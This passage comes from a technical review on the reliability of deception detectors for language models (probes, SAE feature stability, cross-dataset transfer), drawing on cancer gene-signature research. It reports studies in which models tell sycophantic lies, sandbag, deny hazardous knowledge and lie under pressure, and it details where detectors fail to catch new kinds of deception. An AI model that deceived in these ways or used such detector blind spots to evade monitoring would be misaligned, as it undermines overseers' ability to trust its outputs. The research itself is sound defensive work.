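Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c).

For the toxicity probes of Wehner and Fritz, c was 0.25. If two builders each averaged ten such probes, the agreement between their averages should rise to 2.5 ÷ 3.25, or 0.77.

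But ten probes with 500 examples each use 5,000 examples, and the builder could have trained one probe on all of them. At c = 0.25, the independent error in a direction has three times the squared length of the part that all the probes share. If using ten times as many examples reduces the error's squared length to a tenth, the cosine between two probes trained on 5,000 examples each is also 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3) = 0.77. For the mass-mean probe, averaging the ten directions gives exactly the same direction as training on all the examples if every sample has the same number of examples per class and the builder skips the rescaling, because an average of averages over equal groups is the overall average.

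Resampling the same 500 examples doesn't help. A probe trained on a resample has the error from the original 500, and resampling adds roughly as much again. Averaging ten of these probes shrinks only the error added by resampling, from 3 to 0.3, so the cosine between two builders' averages is 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 0.3), or 0.23.

| What each builder does | Examples per builder | Expected cosine between the two builders |
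|---|---|---|
| Trains one probe | 500 | 0.25 |
| Averages ten probes trained on resamples of the same examples | 500 | 0.23 |
| Averages ten probes trained on separate examples | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Trains one probe on all the examples | 5,000 | 0.77 |

A builder can easily overlook this because probes trained on resamples of one dataset look alike. In this calculation, their cosine with one another is 4/7, or 0.57. With that value and K = 10, the formula gives a predicted agreement of 0.93 with another builder, but the actual agreement would be 0.23.

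These figures assume independent errors that shrink in proportion to the sample size, and penalized logistic regression may not meet these assumptions exactly. Averaging is still useful when two teams can exchange probes but not transcripts. It adds no computation at run time, because the average of ten linear scores equals the score along the average direction.

### Consensus in interpretability research

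Interpretability researchers have begun to apply the same idea to explanations such as circuits. A circuit is the small set of connected features that accounts for a particular output. To find one, researchers compute a large graph of how strongly features influence one another on a given prompt, then delete the weak parts. The resulting circuit depends on the cut-offs they choose.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to this problem by varying the cut-offs instead of the data. It prunes one graph under several settings and keeps only the connections that remain under every setting. On two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the union of all the pruned graphs.

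Parekh also tested whether the consensus features affect the model's output. On 20 prompts, he replaced their activations with ones from a prompt that has a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift averaged 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 1.6 for features matched on influence. Replacing every feature in the union gave 34.2.

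If each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the looser ones keep, the consensus is just the result of the strictest setting. This happened on all 50 Gemma prompts with three nested settings. Parekh avoided this by combining strict cut-offs for features with loose ones for connections, and vice versa. With nine such settings, the consensus matched the result of a single setting on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

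Parekh notes that the error bound doesn't carry over, because he chose the settings himself instead of drawing them at random. The consensus also accounts for only one source of instability, because all the pruned versions for a given prompt come from the same graph. The prompts were short factual questions, and rewording one might produce a different circuit.

Recurring across datasets is a harder test for a feature than recurring across resamples of one dataset. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features that predict when Google's Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They trained probes on eight datasets and scored each feature by its rank in each probe and how well that probe worked. To qualify, a feature needed evidence from at least two datasets, and its weights had to have mostly the same sign.

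They also filtered out artifacts, such as features that respond to the letter of the correct option, the prompt template or the order of the answers. Looking for recurring evidence could not have removed these artifacts alone, because they had converted all eight datasets to the same lettered format. Some features with strong evidence did fail the filter. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 qualified. The researchers kept the best 300 and narrowed them to 55 by checking whether each feature's direction favours the right or the wrong answer. Of those 55, 26 still carried a tag for an artifact or a particular subject.

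Nourbakhsh and colleagues then changed the activations of the selected features, one at a time, on the question or the answer options. This corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random active features. The selected features rarely changed an answer, and the direction of their effect varied with the prompt format and the order of the options.

### Errors that every resample shares

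Combining resamples reduces errors that differ from one resample to the next. If every resample has the same error, the wrong feature gets a selection share near 1 and looks especially trustworthy.

Two of the methods that Haury and colleagues tested, relative entropy and the related Bhattacharyya distance, produced gene lists that were more stable than random lists but predicted less well. Both measures tended to select genes with low expression and a few extreme readings. When those readings happened to fall mostly in one group of patients, the groups' variances differed greatly and the gene scored highly. The same genes were selected in sample after sample, almost regardless of which patients had relapsed.

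A confounder has the same effect on a detector. For example, the full stops at the end of AdvBench's harmful requests are in every random half of the data, so a feature that fires on them will reach any threshold. The bound on rarely chosen features doesn't apply to this feature, because the method chooses it consistently. Consistently wrong labels, such as role-play marked as deception, also appear in every resample.

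Two changes to the procedure can expose some of these errors. First, the builder can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. If many of the same features still reach the threshold, the method is picking them for reasons unrelated to deception. Second, to look for confounders, the builder can leave out one whole dataset at a time instead of a random half of the transcripts. A feature that is no longer selected when a particular dataset is missing probably depends on something peculiar to that dataset.

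*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a tool that searches DNA and RNA sequences for features that predict a biological outcome, uses stability as the first of three checks. It tests whether a feature reappears in random subsamples, then whether the feature is associated with the outcome by itself, and finally whether the model loses accuracy without it. Interchangeable features can fail the last check, just as they can fail a vote across resamples.

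## Grouping features that stand in for one another

When several features carry the same information, a selection method picks different ones in different resamples. A detector builder can avoid this by grouping such features and selecting whole groups. Cancer researchers tried this with genes to make signatures more stable and more accurate, but a careful test on six breast-cancer datasets found little evidence of either benefit.

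### Averages over pathways and networks

The simplest version groups genes using a database of pathways, sets of genes that work together in one process. As *Biomarker Gene Signature Discovery Integrating Network Knowledge* explains, researchers replace the genes in each pathway with a single number, such as their mean or median expression, and relate these numbers to the outcome with ordinary methods. Other researchers group genes whose expression rises and falls together, or genes whose proteins interact.

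Chuang, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Network-based classification of breast cancer metastasis*, grouped genes using a map of protein interactions. Their program starts from one gene and repeatedly adds the neighbour on the map that most strengthens the link between the group's average expression and the patients' outcomes. It stops when no neighbour strengthens that link further. It repeats this process from every gene on the map, then discards groups that fail tests of statistical significance.

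The program found 149 of these subnetworks, containing 618 genes, in van de Vijver's cohort and 243, containing 906 genes, in a second cohort. The genes in the subnetworks overlapped by 12.7% between the two cohorts, compared with 7% for genes chosen one at a time. According to UC San Diego's news release *Will Breast Cancer Spread?* (2007), the method predicted metastasis with roughly 72% accuracy, an improvement of about 9% over the two main sets of single-gene markers. The subnetworks also included genes that a ranking would miss. The cancer gene P53 connected several of them, although its expression did not differ significantly between patients who did well and those who did badly.

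### A test on six cohorts

*A Critical Evaluation of Network and Pathway-Based Classifiers for Outcome Prediction* (Staiger, Cadot and colleagues, 2012) compared single genes with Chuang's method and two others, one that averages the expression of the most informative genes in each pathway and one that uses differences in expression between a highly connected gene and its neighbours. Each of the six cohorts had between 97 and 248 patients, with measurements of 11,601 genes. The researchers trained classifiers on one cohort and tested them on another, for all 30 combinations.

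None of the three methods predicted outcomes better than single genes when the classifier assigned each patient to the group with the nearer average profile. The method based on differences did clearly worse, as did Chuang's method on one of the interaction maps. Pathway averages beat single genes when the researchers used logistic regression, but logistic regression was generally the worse classifier.

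To look for an explanation, Staiger and colleagues fixed the number of features at 50, 100 or 150, limited the single genes to those in the databases, merged cohorts to get larger training sets, and repeated the comparison using only tumours with the oestrogen receptor. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, grouping had no significant advantage in any of these tests.

Staiger and colleagues also shuffled the gene names in each database 25 times, which kept the structure of the groups and networks but made their contents meaningless. Classifiers built from the shuffled databases usually did about as well as those built from the real ones. They suggest that so many genes are associated with outcome in breast cancer that a search will find predictive groups in almost any network. Venet's random gene sets predicted survival for much the same reason.

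The earlier studies had reported gains partly because their tests were less strict. Chuang's team found subnetworks in one cohort, then used a second cohort to rank them again, choose how many to include, and measure accuracy. The test patients had therefore already influenced the classifier.

The gain in stability also mostly disappeared when Staiger and colleagues compared lists with the same number of genes. On three of the interaction maps, Chuang's method had produced gene lists that overlapped more between cohorts than lists of single genes did, but 50 subnetworks contain far more than 50 genes, and longer lists overlap more. At equal length, only pathway averages from the largest database still overlapped more than single genes, and only on one of two measures.

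In *Current composite-feature classification methods do not outperform simple single-genes classifiers* (2013), Staiger's team again found no gain in accuracy from grouping genes. Grouping can help slightly on other tasks. *netDx*, a method that compares patients pathway by pathway, identified one subtype of breast tumour with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.96 when it treated all gene expression as one feature. This task is much easier than predicting whether a cancer will spread.

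### Stability and accuracy are separate gains

Averaging can make a ranking more stable even when it doesn't improve predictions. Suppose two unrelated properties of a tumour have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome, and 50 genes measure each property as noisily as in the earlier example. A single gene's correlation with the outcome is then 0.22 or 0.13, depending on which property it measures. In a study of 77 patients, a gene for the weaker property would rank above a gene for the stronger one about 28% of the time. Averaging each group of 50 genes raises the correlations to 0.48 and 0.29. The gap between them is more than twice as wide and the sampling noise is slightly smaller, so the weaker group ranks first only about 8% of the time.

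A classifier that adds up many genes already has most of this benefit. In the earlier example, the average of 70 noisy copies had a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome, compared with 0.80 for a perfect measurement of the hidden signal. Dividing the 70 genes into seven groups of ten, averaging each group and then averaging the groups gives the same score.

Poorly chosen groups make predictions worse. The average of five noisy copies of the hidden signal has a correlation of 0.75 with it. Adding five equally noisy genes that carry none of the signal lowers the correlation to 0.62.

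### SAE dictionaries change between runs

Unlike genes, which stay the same from one cohort to the next, SAE features can change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, changing only the seed. For one component of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. They found the same problem in three models and with several types of SAE. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break activations down, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

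In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept only the 64 largest activations for each token, a design called TopK. All 96 were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

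Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features from different runs as a match if the cosine between their dictionary directions was at least 0.7. For each feature in one run, they computed

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a match) / 95.

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

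Features are very unlikely to match by chance at this threshold. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given feature. But at a cosine of 0.7, one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49), so matched features may fire on somewhat different text.

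Dictionary size seems to explain much of the gap between 75% and 30%. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They used the same threshold of 0.7. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Share with a match in another run |
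|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models, so the smooth decline is partly coincidence. Even within the Gemini results, the largest dictionary could use 64 features at once, while the other two could use only 32. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising this limit made more features unstable.

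Peng and colleagues explain the decline by proposing that a model's representations consist of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Consistent with this, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. In about 80% of comparisons at sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a feature that persisted in this way fired more often than one that did not. Detectors that depend on rare features are therefore likely to be more affected by retraining the dictionary with a new seed.

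Using different dictionaries adds to the instability from using different transcripts. In the earlier sample-size example, two builders with 500 transcripts each shared 51% of their features when they used the same dictionary. If each trained a separate SAE and 75% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other, the overlap would be about 38%. If 30% had a counterpart, the overlap would be about 15%.

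### Unstable features share a region

In GPT-2, the unstable features tend to be minor. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and many respond to fragments of spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone in 88 of 100 cases.

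To measure how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of features to zero. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing unstable features did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, or to GPT-2's prediction of the next token when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

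These are averages over ordinary web text, in which deception is rare. A feature that fires only when a model hides something would hardly affect either average, so these averages alone don't justify discarding unstable features.

Unstable features are also less random than they look, because the region of activation space they occupy together recurs even though the individual features seldom do. Suppose one dictionary has features at 0° and 120° in a plane, and another has features at 60° and 180° in the same plane. The largest cosine between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is 0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both pairs span the plane.

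Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial activations. In a 32-dimensional space, they built 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, then trained SAEs from several seeds. The SAEs recovered the general features almost every time, but those in the plane only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one run captured the unstable sets of other runs almost as well as their own. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a typical direction's squared length. More specific evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run, which recognised them nearly as well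 in another. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may have a different cause.

### Choosing or building a steadier dictionary

Longer training helps only up to a point. With ten billion tokens, about 8% of the features in GPT-2 were still unstable. The type of SAE makes more difference:

| Type of SAE | Average features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable features |
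|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% |

Lieberum's team used JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature, for its published Gemma 2 dictionaries. The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from stable features. They pooled the dictionaries from several runs, dropped near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the features with the lowest rates did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

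On standard tests, the pooled SAE was about as good as an ordinary one. Its best single feature scored 0.673 at classifying texts, against 0.656 for the ordinary SAE, and its feature descriptions scored 0.850 against 0.818. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove or change particular information. The reappearance rates of some of its features fell during the extra training, so a builder should measure the rates again afterwards. Pooling a modest number of runs removed most of the unstable features, but each source run used a billion tokens, which takes considerable compute for a large model.

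Checking whether features reappear is also useful for testing explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features reappeared across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found.

### A procedure for grouping features

A builder with a published dictionary and a set of labelled transcripts can form groups and test them as follows. The cut-offs are starting points, and the builder should try several.

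1. **Measure similarity without the labels.** For each pair of features that fire often enough to be candidates, compute the cosine between their dictionary directions and the correlation between their activations across the training transcripts.
2. **Form the groups.** Merge two groups when their members have an average cosine above 0.5 or an average correlation above 0.7. Using averages prevents a chain of loosely related features from ending up in one group.
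3. **Score each group.** The simplest score standardises each feature's activation and takes the mean. If the members point in different directions, multiply each activation by the feature's direction and add up the results. This gives a vector that depends less on how a particular dictionary divided the region, and the builder can fit a small probe to it.
4. **Select groups and compare them with two baselines.** To see whether grouping improves accuracy, shuffle the features among groups of the same sizes, as Staiger's team did with genes. To see whether it improves stability, compare the selected groups with the same total number of single features.
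5. **Repeat everything with an SAE from a new seed.** On transcripts that played no part in the selection, correlate the score of each selected group with the scores of all groups from the new dictionary. Count a group as surviving if its best correlation is at least 0.9 and its counterpart is also selected. With 200 transcripts, the best of 4,000 unrelated groups would reach only about 0.25 by chance.

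The two similarity measures find different kinds of groups. Features with unrelated directions may fire on the same transcripts because those transcripts share a topic. Such a group can reappear with every seed because the topic is always in the data, so it still needs the earlier checks for confounders.

Cosine is better at finding duplicates than at finding the pieces of a broader feature. Peng and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 features had one that fired on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, separate features fired on words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. With 131,072, the general feature reappeared alongside the specific ones. The specific features rarely fire on the same text, and in a dictionary of 32,768 features the typical cosine between such features was only 0.14, so the cut-offs above would miss them. A general deception feature might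 similarly split into features for particular kinds of deception. The builder can look for the general feature in a smaller or larger dictionary, or use an SAE that allows more features to fire at once, which removed the effect in this case.

If training a second SAE is too expensive, published dictionaries of other sizes for the same layer can substitute, although a group may fail to reappear in one of them because of the different size rather than the different seed.

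### Does a detector need a feature list?

For detection alone, the evidence favours an ordinary probe on the full activations. The tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, described earlier, showed no overall gain from SAE-based probes. Moustafa and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe for deception, using activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 features. They trained logistic-regression probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They also trained separate probes on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half, using activations taken after a follow-up question that asked whether the last response was deceptive. The table gives the AUROCs.

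| Kind of lie | Trained on DolusChat: activations | Trained on DolusChat: SAE features | Trained on the same kind: activations | Trained on the same kind: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
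| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The probes trained on DolusChat give little evidence about which input is better, because most of them did no better than guessing. The more informative probes, trained on the same kind of lie, did nearly as well with SAE features as with activations, so the SAE had kept most of the usable information without making it easier to find. These probes could use the whole dictionary, but a list of 100 features would keep less of that information.

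A probe also needs less compute. For each token, it multiplies the activations by one weight vector, while a rule over 100 features needs 100 such products. With a TopK SAE, the rule needs one for every feature in the dictionary, because which features fire depends on how they all rank.

The builder can still use features to explain a probe. Since an SAE approximates the activations x by a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation fᵢ, the probe's score splits into

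w · x + b = constant + Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · (x − x̂).

Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's contribution to the score on a given transcript. The last term is the part the SAE missed. If it varies a lot between deceptive and honest transcripts, no list of features will fully explain the detector.

A new seed changes the individual contributions, but the sum of the contributions, the constant and the last term stays the same, and so does the verdict. Suppose two features in one dictionary contribute 0.9 and 0.6 to a score, and a single feature in another dictionary contributes 1.5. The two lists look different, but if the builder groups these features and reports the group's total, both explanations show 1.5 for that group.

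## Training and testing on several kinds of deception and harm

A detector can pass the checks described so far and still recognise only the kind of deception its builder collected. Similarly, a gene-expression signature can work on one hospital's patients and fail on another's. Cancer researchers measured this problem by changing the test patients, first within a study and then between studies.

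### Repeated splits within one study

Van 't Veer's team divided 97 patients once, into 78 for training and 19 for testing, but a signature can look much better with some divisions than with others. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalysed the seven largest published studies that tried to predict cancer outcomes from microarrays. They divided each study's patients at random many times, selected the genes again each time, and counted how many test patients the signature misclassified. In five of the seven studies, the signatures did no better than chance.

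Drier and Domany explain that repeatedly splitting the data produces a distribution of success rates, which shows how often a result as good as the published one would occur. For many studies, such a result would occur very rarely.

The count of five depends partly on the method. With cross-validation instead of random splits, only one of the seven datasets yields uninformative classifiers. In a later article, *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (2007), Michiels and colleagues accept that the published signatures have some prognostic value, but argue that many other combinations of genes would predict outcomes equally well. They had drawn 78 of van 't Veer's 97 patients 500 times and listed the top 50 genes each time. Across the 500 lists, 564 genes appeared at least once, and only 14 of the published 70 appeared on more than half.

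Michiels and colleagues also explain that repeated splitting can't replace testing on new patients, because each split produces its own gene list and rule. The results therefore describe the procedure, not the particular signature a doctor would use. When they checked the 70-gene signature on 180 patients from van de Vijver's cohort who had not been in the original study, it flagged 93% of those whose cancer spread within five years, but also 47% of those whose cancer did not. In another group of 307 patients, the figures were 90% and 58%.

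The same people often both build and validate a predictor. Ioannidis (2005), in *Microarrays and molecular research*, warns that such a team may choose the best-performing pair of training and test sets without realising it. He wants several completely independent teams to do the validation.

### Leaving out a whole cohort

Leave-one-cohort-out testing trains on every cohort except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each cohort. Trippa, Parmigiani and colleagues (2015) do the reverse in *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*. They train on a single dataset and test on each of the others, which they call leave-one-in. Probe researchers often do the same and call the resulting table a transfer matrix.

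| Test | Training data | Test data | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Part of one dataset | The rest of that dataset | Performance on more of the same |
| Leave-one-in | One dataset | Each of the others | How well a detector from one dataset works elsewhere |
| Leave-one-out | All datasets but one | The one left out | Performance on a new dataset |
| Joint training | Part of every dataset | The rest of every dataset | Whether one detector can cover all the known datasets |

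Random splits overstate accuracy the most. On eight breast-cancer datasets, cross-validation within a dataset gave every learning method a higher accuracy than testing on other datasets did. It also ranked the methods differently, so a researcher who relied on it could choose the wrong method.

Leave-one-in results can vary widely between pairs of datasets. *A gene sets approach for identifying prognostic gene signatures for outcome prediction* tested 2,411 gene sets on all 30 pairings of six datasets. The best set was right for 67.6% of patients on average, but its accuracy ranged from 54.7% to 74.6% across pairs. Neither chip type nor patient characteristics explained the differences. The average is also somewhat too high, because the best set was chosen using the same 30 results.

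### Pooling cohorts without mixing their measurements

Researchers can also analyse several cohorts together. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues, 2008) pooled 2,833 tumours from 18 datasets. The researchers could not merge the measurements directly because the laboratories had used different platforms. The genome-wide platforms had only 1,963 of 17,198 genes in common.

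They therefore tested each gene's association with survival separately in each dataset, expressed the result as a z score (the number of standard errors from zero), and combined the z scores. In its simplest form, the combined score from K datasets is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K.

A feature with a z score of 1.5 in each of five datasets is not significant in any of them at the usual cut-off of 1.96, but its combined score is 3.4. A feature with a z score of 6 in one dataset and 0 in the other four has a combined score of 2.7. Pooling ranks the consistent feature higher, but both pass the cut-off, so a builder should look at the separate scores before trusting a combined one.

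Wirapati and colleagues allowed each dataset its own baseline risk when they compared whole signatures, so a signature could not look predictive merely because its scores were higher in a cohort of sicker patients.

All nine signatures they tested performed about equally well. Keeping only the genes linked to cell division did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it, while the remaining genes alone usually did worse. Of the 524 genes most clearly associated with survival, 71% closely followed cell division.

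Pooling the cohorts revealed the signal they shared. But the signatures put nearly all tumours without the oestrogen receptor in the high-risk group, so they did little to help doctors distinguish between patients with these tumours. Wirapati and colleagues called for separate signatures for this group. A detector trained on several kinds of deception pooled together could fail in the same way on a kind that lacks the common signal.

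### Probes that recognise falsehood but miss sycophancy

Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on others. They used five kinds of true and false statements (definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and moral judgements) and two kinds of lies.

One kind of deception was sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer to agree, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with the model's reply to the same question when the expert favoured its original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both replies, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

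The other kind used a prompt with instructions for the model to play a dishonest person. This reversed the user's expectations, so a true statement counted as the lie.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-reversed lies. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying, because it is debatable whether an expectation-reversed lie, which is a true statement from a character who is supposed to lie, should count as a lie.

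Yet a single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose activations have three coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Lies of kind A raise the first two coordinates by 3. Lies of kind B raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 3. Lies of kind C raise only the third, by 4. A mass-mean probe trained on equal numbers of each kind would have these AUROCs:

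| Training data | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Suppose deception of kind A raises two coordinates of a model's activations equally, while kind B raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. A probe trained only on A uses both coordinates, which cancel out on B, so the probe is useless there. Training on both kinds leaves only the first coordinate, which works for either. Poor transfer between two kinds therefore doesn't prove that they have no direction in common. But the probe trained on A and B is still useless on a third kind, C, that doesn't change the first coordinate.

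Ying and colleagues trained their general probe jointly on examples of every kind of deception they tested it on. Its success shows that one direction can cover the known kinds, but not whether the probe would catch a new one. The researchers warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector, and they recommend training on the most diverse data possible.

Chat training also seems to cause part of the failure on sycophancy. Probes for the kinds of truth other than ethics reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama 70B without chat training, compared with 0.62 in the chat version under the same settings.

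### General directions can detect without steering

A direction that predicts lies may not help produce them. Ying and colleagues compared general and specific directions by training a probe on all the kinds together, removing its direction from the activations, and training another probe on what remained. They repeated this to get several general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the kind. After removing the general directions and those shared by only some of the kinds, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were near chance on the rest.

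They then pushed the activations of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along these directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the specific directions made the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the general direction made it about 7% less likely.

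The comparison is biased towards the specific directions, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them came from factual statements, which resemble the test questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage than the general one. A test on several kinds of lie would be fairer. Still, a builder has no reason to assume that the best direction for detection will also work well for changing the model's behaviour.

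### Two thousand probes from different instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked for a good general probe in another way. They gave Google's Gemma 2 9B simple factual statements under two system prompts, an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive. They then trained a probe to identify, from the activations, which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

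The pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes trained with different prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of token. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Their prompts described anything from a white lie to a forgery, but they tried only three layers on Gemma, and their facts were all short statements. The result is good evidence that the prompts matter a lot, but not that training data in general matters little, because the prompts are part of what distinguishes the two classes in that data.

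Natarajan and colleagues then held the other choices constant and compared probes on ten datasets of deception. A probe trained on the usual prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on 150 separate transcripts from three of the datasets reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When the researchers picked the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset, the mean was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the usual prompts.

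| Dataset | Usual prompts | Best of 16, picked for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Repeating those lies when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Persuading a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The largest gain is on a dataset where the usual probe's AUROC was 0.374, so reversing its scores would already raise the AUROC to 0.626. One example suggests why the scores were backwards. The model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, gave an executive a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, and the usual probe flagged it as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

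### Why picking the winner afterwards overstates the gain

The gains of 0.032 and 0.108 aren't comparable because the researchers chose the general probe on separate transcripts, but chose each specialised probe on the same transcripts they used to score it. Every probe's measured AUROC is partly due to chance, so the AUROC of a probe chosen for scoring highest is likely to be too high.

The sandbagging dataset has 74 honest and 127 deceptive transcripts. If 16 probes classified them at random and independently, the best probe would score about 0.57 on average. Averaging over ten datasets doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward in all of them. The real probes' scores are correlated, which makes the bias smaller, but some of the 0.108 must come from it.

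On each of the ten datasets, at least one of the 16 specialised probes beat the usual one. This is weak evidence too, because if all 17 probes were equally good, at least one specialised probe would still beat the usual one on 94% of datasets, and on all ten about 55% of the time.

Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of each dataset, then ranked the probes again on the other half. The same probe came first in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance, so the wins were not pure luck. But they report only the ranks, not the winner's average AUROC on the second half, which would have given the corrected gain.

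They also created a new dataset for each of the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should perform best. The matching probe beat the usual one on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This supports using specialised probes when the type is known, but in deployment a builder seldom knows which type to expect.

### Restricting what a probe can use

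A probe may fail on a new kind of deception because it relies on quirks of its training data. One remedy is to train it on fewer coordinates. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played lies by Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other datasets. They represented the activations with their first 100 principal components, the successive directions along which the training activations vary most.

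To find out whether a good subset of components existed, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. With 8 to 15 components, the result came close to that of a probe trained on the target itself. This result is an upper limit because the search uses labels from the target, which a builder would not have for an unknown kind of deception or harm.

Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose the components without any target data. For each component, a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details.

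| Test dataset | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

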